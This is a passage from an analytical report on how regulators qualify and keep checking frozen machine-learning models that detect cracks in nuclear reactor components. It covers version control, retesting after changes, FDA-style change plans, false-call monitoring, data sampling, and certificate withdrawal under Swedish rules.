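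Spot checks would be easier than they were in Gujarat, where engineers had to travel to each plant and the pollution might have changed by the time they arrived. Because a frozen model's output doesn't change, the regulator could rerun the model on the saved recordings from one trial in five and compare its marks with the list of flaws. This would reveal a false record but not whether the listed flaws were too easy to find, so the regulator would also need a second specialist to review the choice of flaws.

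Central payment would probably help less. The three Swedish operators could pay their fees into a fund that the regulator controls, so that SQC's income from a qualification would not depend on pleasing the operator that ordered it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for urgent work on broadly similar payment models for auditors of leading AI companies. But all the fund's money would still come from the same three operators, which would still have a common interest in easier qualifications.

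SQC may not be as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors were. Those auditors sold cheap reports in a crowded market, and the regulator rarely used them. SQC has a regulator's approval to lose and a reputation in a small industry. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better reasons to be accurate, but add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not reliably produced honest reports without oversight. A single verdict on a reactor-head model also matters far more to the client than one factory's audit, so the pressure on the auditor could be greater.

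There is fairly strong evidence that auditors slant their reports when clients choose and pay them and nobody checks the work. That evidence is much weaker for tests that are hard to manipulate, and there is none for inspection models. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore probably pay for a second specialist to examine the list of flaws before trying to reform the auditor's fees.

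## What is checked again after approval?

A certificate covers one fixed version of a model, but the developer will want to improve the model, the plant will replace probes and computers, and the metal will age. Before approving a model, the auditor should settle which changes require another test and how to detect a decline in the model's performance when its software hasn't changed.

### Tying the certificate to a version

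The Ringhals model stays frozen in service. Thiago Seuaciuc-Osorio, a technical leader at EPRI, told EPRI Journal that "qualification would be impossible" if the model kept learning.

The certificate should let plant staff confirm that they have the right version. For a model, it would give the version number, the checksums of the weights and of the software that prepares the recordings, the threshold, the permitted probe and settings, and the scope of validity. The certificate can name only the inspection procedure if the procedure contains these details. But if the procedure calls for "the current version" of the software, the developer can replace the model without changing the approved document.

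ENIQ lets a plant make purely editorial changes to a procedure without a new assessment, as long as someone can trace the current text back to the certified revision. Technical changes should always go to the qualification body. No change to a network's weights can count as editorial, because nobody can tell what the change does by reading the weights. Changes to the software around the model are harder to classify. New help text is harmless, but a paler colour for the model's marks might cause analysts to overlook some of them. Separate checksums for each file at least show which files have changed.

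### How much to test again

SQC responds to a change with either a requalification or a new qualification. According to Hjern, a minor change needs only a requalification, which repeats the relevant parts of the original process. A minor change must leave the influential parameters, meaning everything that could affect the result, largely as they were. A new qualification is necessary when changes are so extensive that the old one no longer applies. Hjern's examples are new inspection conditions, a changed technique and changed evaluation criteria.

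Retraining probably requires a new qualification, because ENIQ regards the choice of datasets as an influential parameter. Requiring one for a threshold change from 0.60 to 0.59 would be excessive, although a strict reader could demand it because a threshold is an evaluation criterion. It is more practical to ask how much of the original evidence is still valid after a change. The table starts with the changes that need the least retesting.

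| Change | Evidence the auditor can reuse | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the procedure | All of it | Nothing, but record the revision and notify the qualification body |
| New computer or software library | The trial recordings and their scores | Rerun the recordings and compare the scores |
| Lower threshold | The scores | Recount the false calls, and retest the analysts if they get many more marks |
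| Higher threshold | The scores | Recount the missed flaws and check the remaining margin |
| Changed preparation of the images | The raw recordings | Rerun the recordings and repeat the tests of gain and other tolerances |
| Retrained model | The raw recordings, if the developer has never had them | A full blind trial, preferably with some new flaws, and the tolerance tests |
| New probe or beam angle | The mock-ups | Scan every flaw again and repeat the trial, probably after retraining |
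| New component or material | Very little | Start again with a new detection target, justification, mock-ups and trial |

The qualification body can do much of this with little extra work if it has kept the raw recordings from the trial. Suppose the faintest crack in the trial scored 0.71 and the vendor wants to raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.70. The qualification body can see from the saved scores that the model would still find every trial crack, though the faintest would pass by only 0.01. It shouldn't reveal the 0.71, or the vendor could choose the highest threshold that passes.

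After a model is retrained, the auditor should compare the old and new versions flaw by flaw. The new version might find 39 of 40 flaws where the old one found 38, yet miss a deep crack beside a weld repair that the old one found. A plant with many repaired welds might then be safer with the old version.

A new version can also help check past inspections. Once the new version has qualified, the plant can run it on recordings from earlier outages and have analysts examine any place that only the new version marks. Most of these marks will be false calls, but a few could be cracks that the old version missed.

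The Swedish nuclear power companies require the vendor to tell SQC and the licensee about changes to equipment and procedures, and SQC decides whether the changes need a supplementary qualification. This relies on the vendor to recognise and report each change. Comparing checksums before each inspection protects against updates that the vendor considered too trivial to report.

### A second model that keeps learning

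ENIQ excludes continuous learning from the scope of its guidance, but mentions one possible scheme for it. In this scheme, one model (M1) is frozen, while a second (M2) learns from new inspection data and is not used until it has qualified.

The main difficulty is labelling the new data correctly. Suppose M1 screens recordings that contain 20 cracks and misses one. Analysts read only the areas M1 marked, so they confirm 19 cracks, and the missed one is labelled as sound metal in M2's training data. M2 is then trained on M1's mistake, and further rounds of training could make the mistake harder to correct. To prevent this, the developer should use unmarked areas as examples of sound metal only if a person has read them independently or there is other evidence that they contain no crack.

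The ban on using M2's results could also prevent a plant from acting on a high M2 score at a place that M1 left unmarked, even though restarting the reactor without examining that place would be hard to justify. The plant could run M2 after the analysts have signed their report but before the restart, and use its results only to add places to examine, never to remove any. This would require an exception to ENIQ's rule. Without one, the plant would have to wait until M2 had qualified to learn of the disagreement.

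### Would advance approval work?

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires another submission when a manufacturer changes a medical device already on the market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A 2022 law lets manufacturers make some updates without a new review each time if they include a "predetermined change control plan" in the original submission.

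FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The previous version (FDA, 2024) divides the explanation of how changes will be made into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Healthcare Dive reports that the changes must keep the device within its intended use and be specific enough to verify and validate.

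A similar plan for crack detection might let a developer retrain a model on more recordings from the same type of tube and probe. The plan would specify in advance the flaws used for testing, the pass mark and the permitted false calls per metre. Plants would get improvements sooner than if every update needed a full qualification, which may lead a developer to leave a known weakness in service for years.

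However, the medical approach depends on a good supply of test cases. In one of FDA's example scenarios, which concerns software for skin lesions, the manufacturer can collect new images from many patients, and a biopsy can often show whether a lesion was cancerous. Reactor-head cracks are rare, and a plant seldom cuts one out to check. The developer of an inspection model would have to test successive versions on much the same flaws, and could gradually fit the model to them.

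Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the plan accepts any new version whose detection rate is at most 2 percentage points below the previous version's. A model that starts at 95 percent could fall to 85 percent after five updates, even though each one passed. The plan should therefore compare every version with a fixed standard.

Under the FDA's approach, the manufacturer runs the agreed tests itself. For crack detection, it would be better for the qualification body to approve the plan and then test each new version on its own secret recordings. This would comply with ENIQ's rule on technical changes and avoid most of the repeated paperwork. The plan would cover new computers and lower thresholds, and perhaps limited retraining if the body regularly added new flaws to its recordings. A new probe or component changes too much to approve in advance.

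Even in medicine, there is little practical experience with these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports on a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, which found that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices do not use them. The letter calls this a "missed opportunity". Manufacturers may also not use the plans because they find it hard to specify future changes precisely enough.

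### What the false-call rate can reveal

A model's performance can also deteriorate when nobody has changed it, for example because a probe has worn out. ENIQ treats the false-call rate as an early warning of this.

In an example with invented numbers, a reactor head has 70 tubes and the model normally makes ten false calls per tube. After ten tubes, the analysts expect about 100 false calls. If false calls occur independently, the total will be between 70 and 130 more than 99 percent of the time. If a worn probe makes the recordings noisier and raises the rate to 15 per tube, the total after ten tubes will be about 150, well above 130. The plant can then replace the probe and rescan ten tubes, instead of discovering at the end that all 70 recordings are poor.

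A real plant should set its limits from past inspections, because false calls tend to cluster around welds and their number will vary more than in this example. It also needs a lower limit, because the Oak Ridge network stopped making false calls when the probe changed.

Now suppose the probe is fine, but three tubes have developed a new type of crack whose echoes resemble those of clean metal. The model gives the cracks a score of 0.1 and leaves them unmarked. It still makes about 100 false calls for every ten tubes, so the monitor shows nothing unusual, and the reactor restarts with the cracks undetected.

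The signal fails here because false calls come only from metal without flaws, which hasn't changed. ENIQ's reasoning works when the recordings as a whole become unfamiliar, as they do with a worn probe or a rough surface, but not when only the flaws are unfamiliar.

The count is also accurate only if analysts are right when they dismiss a mark. At Palisades, analysts dismissed signals from real cracks for years, and a monitor would have counted each one as a false call. A second analyst should therefore review some of the dismissed marks, especially if the number of dismissals suddenly rises.

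### Reading a sample of the unmarked data

To find a flaw that the model misses, someone has to read data the model hasn't marked. Reading all 70 tubes would take about 105 hours at 90 minutes each, but reading a random 5 percent of the unmarked data would take about five hours.

This offers little protection for a single inspection. If the model has missed one crack, a 5 percent sample has only a 5 percent chance of including it, and the analyst still has to recognise it. A clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the reactor head has no missed cracks.

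Sampling becomes more useful when plants combine their results. Suppose the same model misses one crack of the same new type at each of 40 plants. If every plant reads 5 percent of its unmarked data, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one sample includes one of these cracks. If analysts recognise only half of the cracks they see, the chance of finding one is 64 percent. If someone is collecting the results, they can then warn all 40 plants.

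Analysts can also read the places that scored just below the threshold, or those where the echoes have changed since the last outage. The first method is good for finding faint cracks of a familiar type, but it would miss the crack that scored 0.1. The second might catch that crack if its echoes differ even slightly from the earlier recording. Some of the sample should still be random, because any rule for choosing places can miss some cracks.

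#### Adding known flaws

A plant can also insert virtual flaws into copies of its new recordings and count how many the model marks. If the model found all 20 of these flaws in earlier recordings but finds only 14 now, something about the data has changed. When analysts review the copies too, the test also checks their attention. Somebody outside the team should keep the list of inserted flaws, and the analysts should also read the original files, so that nobody mistakes a real crack for a virtual one.

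A test with virtual flaws can miss a worn probe. A worn probe may send less sound into the metal, which weakens the echoes from real cracks. But the virtual crack's echo comes from an older recording made with a good probe, so it stays strong and the model still finds it. The plant should therefore also scan a metal reference piece containing a real or manufactured crack at the start and end of each shift. Neither test covers types of flaw that nobody thought to include.

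Occasionally a crack is found in some other way, such as through a leak or when workers cut up a replaced part. When experience at a plant contradicts the qualification, ENIQ requires the qualification body's file to be updated and says the consequences should be analysed. It also warns against relying on experts' impressions of plant experience, and notes that plant findings often need further evaluation, which may include cutting up the part.

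### Deviations from the approved system

Sometimes a plant can't follow the qualified procedure exactly, for example if a probe breaks during an outage and the only spare is a slightly different model. Under the Swedish rules, the vendor then has to write a deviation report with a technical justification. SQC assesses the consequences and replies by letter, stating any corrections needed before the system can be used again without a deviation. The parties agree on a deadline so that a corrected procedure is ready for the next inspection. If the vendor doesn't make acceptable corrections, the system loses its approval.

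A deviation in technique goes to SQC, but a limit on coverage, such as a part of the tube that the probe can't reach, goes to the accredited inspection body. If the model stops halfway through a file, the plant might report the unread half to the inspection body as a limit on coverage, and SQC might never hear that the software failed. It would be safer to report every failure of the model to SQC, even if an analyst later reads the unread half.

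When several plants use the same procedure, SQC must consider whether a deviation at one affects the others, and inform them if it does. It can also issue a letter that corrects or clarifies the procedure until the next revision. If a model turned out to miss cracks near weld repairs, for example, SQC could use such a letter to tell analysts to read all the data from those areas themselves.

#### Periodic reassessment

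Sweden also requires a reassessment every five years, but only for foreign laboratories that rely on their own country's accreditation. SQC has to confirm that they have maintained the conditions of the qualified system. A major revision restarts the five-year period, and SQC decides what counts as major. Laboratories with Swedish accreditation are exempt, presumably because Swedac supervises them.

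The rule therefore depends on who accredited the vendor rather than on the technology. A model could stay unchanged for ten years while probes, repair methods and the types of cracks in the plant changed. A fixed review date would make sense for every learned model, whichever country its vendor comes from.

### Withdrawal and appeal

SQC can withdraw a certificate if the conditions at the plant don't match those of the qualification, or if the technique proves unable to detect or correctly assess the flaws it qualified for. It can also withdraw one if changes take the system outside its accepted tolerances, or if staff depart from the procedure without SQC's acceptance.

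After an analysis of the cause and consequences, SQC's qualification manager decides whether to withdraw the certificate. The vendor and licensee can comment before the decision and appeal it to the radiation safety authority. A withdrawal may last only while SQC investigates, and SQC issues a new version of the certificate if the system proves sound.

SQC should be quick to withdraw a model temporarily. Other plants could continue to rely on a faulty model while SQC waits for a complete analysis. If SQC suspends a sound model, the plants mostly lose time, because analysts have to read all the data again. This works only if the plants still have enough analysts to do this, which is a good reason not to cut their number too far once a model is in use.

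Withdrawing a model also raises doubts about its past inspections. The plant should have people reread the recordings of components that the model cleared, starting with those where a missed crack would be most dangerous. It can do this only if it has kept the complete recordings, not just the areas the model marked.

SQC depends largely on others to tell it that something is wrong. Hjern expects this information to arrive through deviation reports or similar notifications, which come mainly from vendors and plants that benefit from the certificate. Results from sampling and reference pieces should therefore routinely go directly to SQC, even when they look normal.

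SQC must report a withdrawal to the regulator and the affected vendors and licensees, but the rules do not require it to tell the public. Anyone can ask the regulator whether a model has lost its certificate, since documents held by Swedish authorities are generally public unless secrecy law protects them.
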